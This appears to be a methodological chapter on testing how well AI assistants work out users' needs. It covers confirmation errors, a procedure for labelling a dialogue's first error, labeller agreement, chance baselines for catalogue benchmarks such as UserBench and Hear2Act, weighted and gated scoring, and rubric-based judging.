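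Careless agreement is a plain "yes" to a wrong guess. A simulated user that does this has broken its script, but a real person may do it out of haste or politeness. The labeller has to check exactly what the user agreed to. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) audit simulated customers and fault one who accepts a forbidden outcome only if the agent had disclosed the offending detail, such as a fee. The same test works for needs. If the assistant asks "Shall I go with the bedside one?" and the counsellor says yes, the counsellor has agreed to a product and may not have noticed the assumption about sleep.

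In the misread reply, the user never agreed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models often take a fragmentary follow-up as confirmation of their assumptions when the user meant it as a correction. The evidence is indirect and comes from an existing test in which a simulated user gives a complete instruction in pieces and doesn't correct the model's early assumptions. GPT-5.2, since replaced, averaged about 91% when it received the whole instruction at once and 48.5% when it received the pieces.

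Liu and colleagues then added a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. This raised the score to 72.6%. The mediator follows rules drawn from pairs of failed and successful conversations. One example is to treat users as dissatisfied unless they have explicitly approved the previous solution. But Liu and colleagues didn't count how often a model mistook a fragment for approval, and they didn't test that rule by itself. Some of the 24-point gain may simply come from a tidier prompt.

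The mediator recovered more than half of the lost points without getting anything further from the user, so much of what the assistant needed must already have been in the conversation. This makes it hard to accept their further argument that the user's words leave out information the assistant needs, and that larger models therefore can't close the gap.

A transcript from Xie and colleagues shows a misread reply in detail. A user wants a program that describes the wind with words such as "breezy" and "cold". In a single message, the agent (GPT-5.4) asks about the temperature units, the cut-offs for each word and the length of the phrases. The user doesn't know the units and adds, "Basically I just want it to describe the conditions in a simple phrase". Nothing in the reply concerns the cut-offs. The agent takes it as permission to invent them, and its program reports "freezing with a light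 breeze" where the user wanted "cold and gentle". This user's instructions were to answer any skipped question that the agent repeated, so one more message would have been enough. In a parallel run with an ordinary simulated user, the agent asked a follow-up question, got the cut-offs and wrote a correct program. (The agent missed a detail of the task here and not its purpose, but an assistant can misread a reply about purpose in the same way.)

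The user may also let a wrong assumption stand. For example, the assistant writes "Here's a good one for your bedroom", the counsellor asks what it costs, and from then on the assistant treats the bedroom as settled. Xie and colleagues call this "uncorrected assumptions" and don't count it as an error by the simulated user, since people often fail to object. An assistant therefore can't rely on users to object, especially after it has asked clarifying questions. *Is That Clear?* found that such questions made people less careful.

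How common each route is among real users remains unknown. Xie and colleagues used an automated search to find styles of user behaviour that make a given agent fail while the task stays solvable. These styles lowered GPT-5.4's average score in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. This shows that agents are vulnerable to such users, but not how common such users are, because the search selected styles for the harm they do. The effect also depends on which model plays the user. When two other models played the user with the same instructions, the fall on telephone-support tasks shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5.

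### How often a "yes" is wrong

Suppose half of an assistant's guesses are right, and users say yes to 95% of the right guesses and 30% of the wrong ones. (These rates are invented.) Out of 1,000 guesses, the 500 right ones get 475 yeses and the 500 wrong ones get 150. That makes 625 confirmed needs, of which 150, or 24%, are wrong. In general, if a share $p$ of the guesses is right, and users say yes to a share $a$ of right guesses and $b$ of wrong ones, the share of confirmed needs that are wrong is

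$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}.$$

The next table keeps $a$ at 95% and varies the other two.

| Share of guesses that are right | Users accept 10% of wrong guesses | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 30% | 56% | 68% |

Asking did help in the original example, since half of the guessed needs were wrong before the question and only 24% of the confirmed ones were wrong after it. But treating a yes as certain is still a mistake. A yes is also less reliable when the guess was unlikely to be right, even though that is when an assistant most needs confirmation.

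These averages don't show which users the errors affect. An assistant that always guesses the most common purpose will ask every counsellor whether the machine is for sleep. Any counsellor who says yes confirms a wrong need, although the same answer from a light sleeper would be correct. Testers should therefore report the share of confirmed needs that are wrong both overall and separately for each hidden need.

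### Offering alternatives

"Is it for sleep, for a baby, for an office or for something else?" is safer than "Is it for sleep?" because a bare "yes" doesn't answer it. Take the three equally likely purposes again, and suppose that 30% of users carelessly agree with whatever the assistant proposes, while the rest always answer correctly. If the assistant guesses one purpose at a time, the careless users accept its first guess, which is wrong two times in three. The assistant therefore acts on a wrong need in 20% of all dialogues.

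If the assistant lists the purposes instead, the worst case is that each careless user names one at random, and again 20% of dialogues go wrong. But if half of the careless users reply "yes, that would be great", the assistant can see that they haven't chosen and ask again. Only the other half can mislead it with their first reply, so the figure falls to 10%. With these assumptions, listing the purposes never does worse than guessing one, and it does better whenever a careless reply doesn't name an option.

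This result is calculated rather than tested, and it assumes that the list contains the right purpose. If the list omits counselling, a careful counsellor will choose "something else", but one in a hurry may pick whichever option sounds closest. An open question ("What will you use it for?") avoids this problem and can't be answered with a yes either, but users then have to describe the purpose themselves.

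### Where confirmation worked

Confirmation can be very effective in the right setting. *Finbot* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a payment-support assistant that has to work out which of eight payments a customer means. The study paired 224 real banking questions with made-up payments and had two language models play the customers. Some customers remembered every detail of the payment, some remembered only part, and a quarter were confidently wrong about one detail. The assistant asked one or two questions and ranked the payments. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for customers played by Claude Haiku 5.5 and the second for those played by Llama 3.3 70B.

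| What the assistant does next | Right payment | Wrong payment | None chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its best guess | 74% / 79% | 26% / 21% | 0% / 0% |
| Shows its best two and lets the customer pick one or reject both | 49% / 66% | 2.2% / 4.0% | 49% / 30% |
| Does the same, then shows all eight if the customer rejects both | 66% / 81% | 3.1% / 4.9% | 31% / 14% |

Confirmation reduced wrong selections from 21–26% to 2–4%. Of the payments that customers confirmed from the short list, only about 4% and 6% were wrong, compared with 24% in the invented example. When every customer was confidently wrong about one detail, the best guess was wrong in 42% of cases, but confirmation still kept wrong selections below 6%.

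However, a large number of cases ended with no payment chosen, and many of these customers would have got the right payment if the assistant had acted on its guess. For a payment dispute this trade-off is worthwhile, because the customer can try again, while an answer about the wrong payment may lead to a missed deadline. Showing all eight payments led to the right choice in many of the cases that had ended without one, with only slightly more mistakes.

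Finbot's confirmation lets the customer choose between two payments or reject both. The result therefore supports confirmation that offers alternatives and the option to reject them all, but it gives no evidence about yes-or-no questions such as "Is this to help you sleep?".

### Why a purpose may be harder to confirm

A payment is also easier to confirm than a purpose. It has an amount, a date and a payee, which the customer can compare with a memory or a bank statement, and exactly one payment on the bank's complete list is the right one. A guess about purpose can be partly right. The light sleeper, the parent and the counsellor would all honestly say yes to "So you want to cover up noise?" Some users haven't put their purpose into words before the assistant does, so they have nothing to compare the guess with.

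Finbot suggests that distinguishing details matter. When Nandi and colleagues gave all eight payments the same amount and currency, even a careful customer could not tell 125 of the 224 targets from another payment. Vague descriptions of a purpose create the same problem. No experiment here compares confirming a payment with confirming a purpose on the same users, so how much harder purposes are to confirm is an open question.

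An assistant can get some of the payment's advantages by including in its question a detail that would be false for the other possible purposes. "So people in the waiting room shouldn't be able to follow what's said in your office?" would puzzle a light sleeper, so a yes to it is much stronger evidence than a yes to "cover up noise". To judge whether a confirmation was sound, labellers can list the purposes still possible at that point and ask whether a user with each purpose would have said yes. If all of them would have, the yes confirmed nothing, even if the assistant's guess turns out to be right.

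### One need served and another missed

A user's yes can also be true but narrower than the assistant thinks. One of the simulated customers found by Xie and colleagues takes each question to be only about the item under discussion. When the agent asks whether this is everything, the customer says yes, meaning everything for this exchange, and later brings up an address change or a second item. If the agent explicitly asks about other items, addresses and orders before acting, the customer answers fully.

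Xie and colleagues call the resulting error "premature partial-match commit". The user has confirmed one of several items, and the agent, without checking the rest, takes a step it can't repeat or undo. The sign is an irreversible action, such as placing an order, just after the user has agreed to only part of what they raised. In the white noise case, the counsellor might confirm the waiting room as the problem, and the assistant might then order a machine to stand outside the door, where it would do nothing about the traffic noise.

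The final result alone is a poor guide to this label. In one transcript, a customer wants to change a laptop order in two ways (a new delivery address and a different model) and to exchange a watch. The customer mentions these one at a time, and the agent lists all three changes correctly and gets the customer's approval. The agent then wrongly decides that the shop's rules allow only one change to the laptop order, and the model stays unchanged. None of the six labels applies, because the agent understood the needs and misread the rules, although the result looks like a missed need.

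### Keeping the old need after a correction

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants help polishing a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes in a confident, strategic style. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but still plays down the bad news and tries to impress. Lin and colleagues call these traces of its first assumption "old-hypothesis contamination" and looked for them in writing, planning and coding tasks.

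Lin and colleagues varied the order in which they gave the model the same facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarified request came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous one came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Both models are well out of date, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge. They also accept that order can affect a model for reasons other than a stale assumption.

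Their comparison of what the models said with what they did is more useful for labelling. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases and revised their work in 86.4%. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it in 84.0% and revised their work in 94.3%. Whether an assistant says "Thanks for clarifying!" is therefore weak evidence of whether it has acted on the correction, so the labeller has to look at the answer itself. A practical method is to write down beforehand which features make sense only for the old need (here a sleep timer, a dim night light and advice to put the machine by the bed) and search the final recommendation for them.

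Telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% in a small experiment and removed all measured contamination. But making the model keep a written record of its current interpretation raised the contamination score from 0.177 to 0.295, presumably because it soon treated guesses in the record as facts. This links the error to committing too early, since an assistant that has never settled on sleep has less to undo when the counsellor mentions work.

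Sometimes the facts gradually make the assistant's plan unsound, although no single message corrects it. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 490 scenarios. The models passed 87–96% of the scenarios that required tracking stated constraints. In the Goal Shift scenarios, the conversation moves from an undecided question to practical details, and the assistant should notice that it has to return to the question. For example, the counsellor might ask whether to soundproof the office or move, go on to ask about panels and glue, and mention in passing that the lease ends next month. Pass rates in this group averaged 25% and ranged from 11% for Qwen3.6-27B to 54% for Kimi K3.

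The user never makes an explicit correction here, so these figures don't measure how often models ignore one. They do suggest that the label should also cover implicit corrections. If the user has supplied facts that rule out the old need or plan and the assistant carries on regardless, the labeller can use the same label and note that the correction was implicit.

### Finding the first error in a chain

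One mistake often leads to several others. Suppose the assistant asks whether the machine is for sleep, and the counsellor replies that something soothing would be nice. The assistant takes this as a yes, describes the counsellor as a poor sleeper, recommends a bedside machine and explains how to place it near the pillow. A labeller who marks every faulty sentence will find three or four errors, but correcting the first would probably have prevented the rest.

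Chen and colleagues found that a model's final answer depends heavily on the earlier turns. When they gave a model that had passed a scenario the conversation of one that had failed it, up to the final answer, the model failed in 60.4% of cases. When a failing model took over a successful conversation, it passed in 62.5% of cases. No results changed when models took over their own earlier conversations. A label on the final answer may therefore mark a mistake that the assistant could hardly have avoided by then.

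The following procedure finds the first error:

1. Hide the final score from the labeller.
2. Before each message by the assistant, list the needs that the dialogue so far still supports.
3. Stop at the first message that assumes more than the list allows or ignores something on it, and write down a better move that was available at that moment.
4. Give that message one of the six labels. For wrong-need confirmation, add the route.
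5. Read on, and label a later error separately only if the user had meanwhile said something that should have put the assistant right.

The first error in the example is the confirmation of a wrong need through a misread reply. The pillow and the poor sleep follow from that error, so they get no separate labels. If the counsellor then says that the machine is for work and the assistant offers an office model with a sleep timer, that is a second error, because the correction gave the assistant another chance to get the need right.

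Naming a better move in step 3 keeps labellers from blaming an assistant for a dialogue that could not have succeeded. Annotators working for Xie and colleagues used a similar method on 150 failed dialogues, noting the agent's faulty turn, the rule it broke and a feasible alternative before they looked at the result. They judged 148 of the tasks to be solvable as played and found a specific agent error in 143 of those. They left the other five solvable tasks unlabelled, which is better than forcing a label onto them.

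The error is easier to locate when there is a successful run of the same case for comparison. Elsewhere in the study, Xie and colleagues compared a failed dialogue with a successful one and marked where the agent's behaviour diverged. In the wind example, the runs diverge at the message after the user's partial reply. The agent asks again in one run and starts writing the program in the other.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

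Two people should label the same transcripts independently, and the percentage on which they agree is not enough to judge the scheme. Finbot contains a good example. An AI labeller and one of the paper's co-authors each decided whether 60 answers were complete and supported. They agreed on 52, or 87%, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.37. The AI accepted 50 answers and the co-author 56, and only one set of counts fits these totals:

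| | Co-author accepts | Co-author rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI accepts | 49 | 1 |
| AI rejects | 7 | 3 |

Kappa is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two labellers who accept 50 and 56 of the 60 answers at random will agree on

$$p_e=\tfrac{50}{60}\cdot\tfrac{56}{60}+\tfrac{10}{60}\cdot\tfrac{4}{60}\approx 0.79$$

of them. The observed 0.87 is not much better, and so kappa is $(0.867-0.789)/(1-0.789)\approx 0.37$. The table also reveals the problem more directly. At least one labeller rejected 11 answers, and both rejected only three of these. They agreed about the good answers and hardly at all about the bad ones, which are the ones that an error scheme exists to find.

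In MirageBench, a human annotator and the judge model agreed on 89.8% of 400 claims, barely more than in Finbot, but kappa was 0.863. The sample contained 100 claims for each of the judge's four labels, so chance agreement was only about 25%. A balanced sample like this is good for testing whether people can tell the labels apart. Measuring how reliable the labels are in ordinary transcripts, where some errors are rare, requires a random sample.

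Discarding disagreements makes a labelling scheme look more reliable than it is. When Xie and colleagues had two judge models label agent failures by type, they kept only the cases where both chose the same label, and they warn that this may favour failures that are easy to classify. Their human annotators agreed on 145 of 150 judgements about whether the simulated user had behaved validly, but they report no agreement rate for the error labels. It is better to have a third person settle disagreements and to publish the agreement rate from before that step.

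In this scheme, testers should measure agreement separately on the turn where the first error occurs, its label and the route to a wrong-need confirmation. Agreement will probably be lowest on the route. For example, "Sure, something soothing" could be a careless yes to the question about sleep, or a vague remark that the assistant took for a yes. If the user is simulated, the script and the disclosure rule may show which it was, and testers can ask a real user afterwards what they meant.

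## Scoring a choice from fixed options against the user's preferences

An assistant can avoid all six errors, work out that the counsellor needs privacy, and still recommend a poor machine. To score the recommendation without a judge, testers can have the assistant choose from a fixed catalogue, as RegretBench does in its product searches. The catalogue lists each machine's features, so a program can check whether the chosen one runs all day, works without a phone app and costs under $60.

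The tester still has to decide how to score a machine that meets only two of the three preferences, an answer that names more than one machine, and a correct choice made by luck. A catalogue also excludes unlisted solutions, so an assistant that suggests a seal under the office door gets no credit. And the answer key treats every preference as fixed in advance, although some form only while the user hears about the options.

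### Four scores for the same two machines

Suppose no machine in the catalogue suits the counsellor completely, and the choice is between two. Both cost 45 dollars, which meets the mild preference. Product X runs all day, which meets the essential preference, but it needs a phone app. Product Y has a dial, which meets the strong preference, but it stops after an hour.

| Scoring rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
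| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weights of 0.5 (essential), 0.3 (strong) and 0.2 (mild) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The same weights, with the essential preference as a gate | 0.7 | 0 |

A gate is a condition that an option must meet to score anything at all. All four rules except the first fit the formula

$$s = g\sum_i w_i m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the option meets preference $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The factor $g$ is always 1 if there is no gate. With a gate, it is 1 for options that meet every essential preference and 0 for the rest.

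Only the gated score fits the counsellor's situation. X is a nuisance between appointments but keeps the sessions private, while Y goes quiet and lets people in the waiting room overhear. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when some machine in the catalogue meets all three preferences, because choosing X is then an avoidable mistake, but it still gives a near miss the same score as a useless answer. Equal weights also give X and Y the same score. Unequal weights separate X from Y, but they give 0.5 both to a machine that only runs all day and to one that meets only the other two preferences.

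Weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 remove that tie. They give each of the eight combinations of met and unmet preferences its own score, and the essential preference outweighs the other two together. But Y would still get 3/7, or 0.43, so the gate is still needed.

A gate works only if the preference it tests is correctly labelled "essential". If the counsellor's sessions last 50 minutes and restarting the machine is no trouble, a machine that stops after an hour is usable, and a score of 0 is far too low. The gated score also gives at least 0.5 to any machine that passes. To get more contrast among acceptable machines, a tester can score only the remaining preferences after the gate, which would give X 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

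### How UserBench scores a trip

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule of this kind to travel planning. Each of its 471 test scenarios involves two to four bookings, such as a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and the user has two to four preferences about each. The opening message describes the trip and includes a request for the cheapest options that satisfy the user, but leaves out the preferences. The assistant has 20 turns, and in each it can search the catalogue, talk to the user or submit an option.

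The user, played by GPT-4o, only hints at preferences. For example, a user who wants hotel parking says it is reassuring to know that "my car is well taken care of". The benchmark has 82 preferences and 902 ways to hint at them. The user answers a specific question by hinting at one matching preference, but asks the assistant to be more specific if the question is vague. After three turns in a row without a useful question, the user volunteers a preference.

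For each booking, a search returns a mixture of four types of option.

| Type | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | meets every preference at the lowest total cost | 1.0 |
| Correct | meets every preference but costs more | 0.8 |
| Wrong | breaks at least one preference, like a flight with a stopover for someone who wants a direct one | 0 |
| Noise | irrelevant or absurd, like a 1,000-hour flight for a million dollars | 0 |

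The total cost includes any extras the user wants, so the option with the lowest fare may not be the best. A scenario's score is the average over its bookings. For example, if the assistant finds the best flight and a hotel that meets every preference but costs more than the best one, it scores 0.9. Partial credit applies only to price, so a hotel that misses one preference out of four scores 0.

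Users in UserBench say at the start which bookings to make, which leaves little of the need to infer. The benchmark therefore tests whether an assistant can find and apply their preferences. Some of these preferences are odd because the researchers combined them at random. In one transcript the user likes hotels rated around 7 out of 10, so an assistant that sensibly offered a 9 would fail. This at least makes it hard to succeed on common sense alone.

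The table shows six of the eleven models. All are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest. "Uncovered" is the share of the user's preferences that came out in the dialogue, including those the user volunteered.

| Model | Best option chosen | Best or correct option chosen | Score, one pick | Uncovered, one pick | Score, several picks | Uncovered, several picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
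| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 36.1% | 0.329 | 27% | 0.710 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5% | 32.8% | 0.317 | 30% | 0.673 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.0% | 31.8% | 0.307 | 34% | 0.612 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.8% | 21.8% | 0.210 | 32% | 0.391 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 18.6% | 0.180 | 29% | 0.182 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 8.0% | 0.125 | 14% | 0.311 | 15% |

(The columns for chosen options refer to the runs with one pick. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score is higher than its share of acceptable options, presumably because the two figures use different averages.)

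The rules make it hard to uncover every preference. In the largest scenarios, the user has twelve preferences and reveals at most one per question. Twelve questions, three searches and three answers take 18 of the 20 turns, so the assistant can waste only two. But the turn limit probably isn't the main problem, because Qian and colleagues found that allowing more turns didn't reliably raise scores, and longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off the subject.

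### What a blind choice would score

A score of 0.329 means little without knowing what an assistant would get by choosing blindly. UserBench's table of statistics gives 1 best, 3 correct, 10 wrong and 5 noise options per booking, or 19 in all. If the assistant is equally likely to pick any of them, its expected score is

$$\frac{1\times 1.0+3\times 0.8}{19}=\frac{3.4}{19}\approx 0.18.$$

Qwen3-8B scored exactly at the chance level, and GPT-4o, the best model, scored less than twice that. An appendix to the paper instead counts three acceptable options, including the best one, which lowers the chance level to 2.6/18, or about 0.14.

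The assumption that all options are equally likely to be chosen is doubtful, because even a weak model should avoid a 1,000-hour flight. When Qian and colleagues removed all five noise options from a subset of the scenarios, GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.340 to 0.344, so it probably wasn't choosing them before. A random choice among the other 14 options would score 3.4/14, or about 0.24, which is a more suitable baseline for GPT-4o.

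They also tried removing five wrong options and keeping the noise options, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.360. That is about as well as an assistant would do by discarding the noise options and choosing at random from the rest, which would score 3.4/9, or 0.38 (0.33 by the appendix's count).

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because an assistant also scores 0 for any booking it doesn't complete, and the blind chooser completes every booking. Unfinished bookings may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below chance. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting unfinished bookings separately. They can also run simple programs on the same cases, such as one that always picks the cheapest realistic option. That program may do better or worse than chance, depending on how the catalogue's author priced the wrong options.

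### Several picks instead of one

Qian and colleagues repeated the test but let the models make several picks for each booking and counted only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.329 to 0.710, even though the share of the user's preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. All eleven models scored at least slightly higher with several picks, although six of them uncovered fewer preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro uncovered more, so better understanding of the user may account for part of their improvement.

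Blind choice improves with extra picks too. With $k$ different picks from the 19 options, the expected score is

$$\frac{k}{19}+0.8\left(\frac{19-k}{19}-\frac{\binom{15}{k}}{\binom{19}{k}}\right).$$

The first term is the probability that the picks include the best option. The bracketed term is the probability that they include a correct option but not the best one.

| Picks per booking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
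|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score of blind picks | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Two blind picks would match the score GPT-4o gets with one pick, and six would match the score it gets with several. An assistant with several picks may not need to decide when to stop, because in the published transcripts the environment shows after each answer whether it was acceptable. The assistant could keep picking until an answer is accepted.

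Running a test several times and keeping the best result has a similar effect. When Qian and colleagues did this, the highest score rose with the number of runs, while the average stayed flat or fell slightly.

An assistant can still offer a choice. Many people would like to see two or three machines, and a shortlist that explains the differences can bring out a preference. But the shortlist shouldn't be scored by its best item. If one of three machines suits the counsellor, the best item gives a score of 1 and the average gives 1/3, which better reflects the work left to the user. Testers could also let the assistant show as many options as it likes but require one final recommendation. In either case, they should publish the number of picks and the matching chance level.

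### Later runs of the same scenarios

Later papers reuse UserBench's scenarios under the name TravelGym, with scores that are hard to reconcile. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the test data and the scoring but gave assistants a new standard interface. GPT-4o scored 0.364, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.347 and GPT-4o mini 0.098. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they trained on this and four other environments scored 0.573. They write that models did substantially worse than in the original benchmark, but for GPT-4o this is true only of the score that allows several picks.

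*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then reported 0.574 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.554 for GPT-4.1 and 0.596 for GPT-4o mini. The last figure is six times what the same model scored in UserRL, so the test must have changed in a way that greatly affects scores.

One known difference is the simulated user, which was GPT-4o in UserRL and GPT-4o mini in InfoPO, but this is probably not the main cause. When Kong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the user, their trained model's average over eight environments, including the travel one, rose only from 0.552 to 0.558. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with nine different simulated users in the same kinds of environment, and its average stayed between 24.5 and 27.6. An average over eight environments could still hide a larger change in one of them. The number of picks is another possible cause, since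 changing it more than doubled GPT-4o's score in the original test.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, used a scale with a maximum of 2.4, so their figures can't be compared with the others, but their comparison of ways to ask questions is still useful. With GPT-4o as the user, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1.437 when it asked questions in ordinary text and 1.249 when it gave the user a form to fill in. With a Qwen model as the user, the form scored slightly higher, at 1.416 against 1.365 for text.

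None of these runs shows how well today's leading assistants would do. A developer who wants to know should test the old and new models in the same set-up, because a comparison with published scores could be off by a factor of six.

### The pull of a plausible option

An assistant that asks nothing will tend to choose whatever looks good in general, so a catalogue should contain attractive options that are wrong for this user. *Hear2Act* includes such options in every scenario. Each catalogue has 11 options. Eight of them cover every combination of meeting or missing the user's three ranked preferences. Another meets all three but is worse in some other respect, and the last two break a requirement in the user's opening request.

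Every dialogue starts with the same tempting recommendation. In one scenario, the owner of a rental home wants a security system that respects guests' privacy. The tempting system has the higher rating, at 4.9 out of 5, and the lower price, at 49 dollars a month with no set-up fee, but it takes 24 to 48 hours to respond. The owner needs immediate alerts, and the best system for that costs 129 dollars a month.

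An assistant succeeds if it ends on the best of the 11 options, which a blind choice would do 9% of the time. *Hear2Act* also reports the share of the assistant's recommendations during the dialogue that met all three preferences and the stated requirements. Two of the 11 options do, so a blind choice would score 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.3% on this measure in a condition where it ended on the best option 79.8% of the time. The first figure can be so much lower because the tempting first recommendation always counts as a miss, however well the dialogue ends. Rates per recommendation are therefore a poor guide to how often users get what they want.

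The scenarios come in two versions, because the benchmark's main subject is tone of voice. In one version, the user puts a remaining objection into words. In the other, the user may say only "Okay, sounds good" in a flat voice, and a model that reads the transcript can't hear the doubt. The researchers tested five text models on both versions, with and without a label after each reply that gave the user's state, meaning whether the user was content with the current recommendation. The label didn't reveal which preference was unmet. These are the averages for the version with unspoken objections:

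| | Transcript only | Transcript and user's state |
|---|---|---|
| Ended on the best option | 26.9% | 63.7% |
| Stopped on an inferior option | 69.7% | 26.7% |
| All three preferences came out | 3% | 30% |

When the user stated objections, the label raised success only from 66.4% to 72.7%. So the models could use an objection once they noticed it, and most failures with unspoken objections came from stopping too soon.

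A smaller experiment with 48 scenarios separates the label's information from its effect on persistence. The success rate was 34.8% without a label, 68.1% with the correct one, and 53.3% with a label that always described the user as dissatisfied, whether or not that was true. More than half of the improvement therefore came from a constant warning not to stop, which contains no information about the user. Adding such a warning to the prompt could raise an assistant's score considerably without making it any better at reading people.

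### Right picks for unknown reasons

In the table above, models with the label ended on the best option in 63.7% of dialogues, but users revealed all three preferences in only 30%. At least a third of all dialogues therefore ended on the best option without the user revealing every preference that made it best. In the home security scenario, for example, Kimi K2.5 learned that the owner needed immediate alerts, recommended the best system and received a satisfied reply. The other two preferences, control by phone app and easy installation, never came up.

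That pick wasn't pure luck, because the alerts had ruled out many systems and the owner's reaction confirmed the choice. With a fixed catalogue, the remaining element of luck is easy to calculate. The program counts the options that still fit everything the user has revealed:

| What the user has revealed | Options that still fit | Chance of picking the best one blindly |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request only | 9 | 11% |
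| Also the hard constraint | 5 | 20% |
| Also the strong preference | 3 | 33% |
| Also the moderate preference | 2 | 50% |

The result should include how many options still fit when the assistant makes its choice. If it picks the best option when five still fit, it deserves credit for the recommendation but has shown only part of the inference. Huang and colleagues' final sufficiency requires the collected facts to leave only one answer, but here even complete knowledge of the preferences leaves two options, and the assistant has to choose between them by comparing their other features.

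### Ties

Papers differ on how to score the runner-up of those two options. *Hear2Act* gives it zero on its main measure, while UserBench gives 0.8 to a correct option that costs too much. UserBench's deduction is justified because its users ask for the cheapest suitable option in their first message. If users state no such preference, a deduction is fair only when the runner-up is worse in some respect and better in none, such as the same machine at a higher price. If one suitable machine is cheaper and the other quieter, and the counsellor has mentioned neither price nor noise, both should get full marks.

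The tie between X and Y under equal weights, by contrast, shows that the weights are wrong, because the counsellor would strongly prefer X. Before running a test, its author can look for pairs of options with the same score and check whether the user would be happy with either.

### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set weights is to have whoever writes the case choose them. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests planning for several travellers at once, gives strong preferences 2 points and weak ones 1, and tells the assistant these values. A plan gains points for including something a traveller wants and loses points for including something a traveller rejects. Leaving either out doesn't affect the score.

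This rule works badly for the counsellor. Suppose running all day is a strong want and the phone app a strong rejection. X then earns 2 points for running all day and loses 2 for its app, while Y, which stops after an hour and has a dial, scores 0 on both. Both cost 45 dollars, so price doesn't separate them, and the useless machine ties with the usable one. The rule would also need a gate.

*TripScore* (2025) applies a gate, then separately scores the plan's quality and its fit with the traveller's preferences. The gate checks the plan's format and common sense, so a feasible plan that breaks the traveller's most important preference would still pass. The overall reward is calibrated to experts, which is a better basis than one author's guess, but experts may care about different things from the traveller.

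A model can also rate whole options instead of weighting preferences. For *ConVerse* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored every option against the user's profile in advance and gave its reasons. For a climber and diver on a medium budget who can't eat gluten, Athens and Barcelona both got 9 and Zurich, which is too expensive, got 4. Such ratings can reflect how features combine, which a weighted sum can't. They also reflect the model's own opinions about travel, which an assistant from the same model family may share. Other models' ratings agreed moderately to well with Claude's, but all of them could still differ from the traveller's own.

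The most direct evidence would come from people in the user's position. In conjoint analysis, a market research method, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them. Having a few dozen counsellors choose between machines like X and Y would show whether an app bothers them more than an extra 20 dollars. It would also show how much counsellors differ, which a single set of weights can't represent.

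Wherever the numbers come from, testers can check whether their exact values matter. X beats Y under any weights that put the essential preference above the strong one, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.5 and 0.3. The order of the leading models in UserBench is more sensitive to the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 found the best option more often than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored higher overall because it chose more options that were correct but not the best, which scored 0.8 each. If those options scored less than about 0.57, Claude would rank above GPT-4o.

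## Judging free-form answers against the user's preferences

Advice has no answer key, unlike a choice from a catalogue. Countless different paragraphs could advise the counsellor equally well on which machine to buy, where to put it and how loud to set it. The same is true of explanations and plans. Testers therefore use a **rubric**, a list of criteria with a description of what earns credit on each, and have a judge apply it. The judge is usually a language model, since people are slow and expensive.

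### From preferences to criteria

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, generated such criteria automatically. They took ten existing tests with known right answers, in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, and invented 100 people to ask the questions. For each pairing of a person and a question, language models chose the attributes of an explanation that matter to that person, such as the amount of jargon or the use of analogies. The models also set the value the person prefers on each attribute and how important it is. Each attribute becomes a criterion, so the same correct solution can score well with one person and badly with another. (ExpectBench also has a judge score criteria one at a time, but takes them from real users' follow-up messages.)

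GPT-4.1 marks each criterion separately and gives a reason. If $g_j$ is its mark out of 5 on attribute $j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, the score is

$$\text{PrefAlign}=\sum_j w_j\,g_j.$$

In one example, an invented 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi wants help with a percentage problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku solves it correctly with algebra and scores 2.82 on her 23 criteria. It gets 5 for its step-by-step structure, 3 for simple language and 1 for analogies. Her importance ratings add up to 92, so a criterion she rates 5 has a weight of 5/92.

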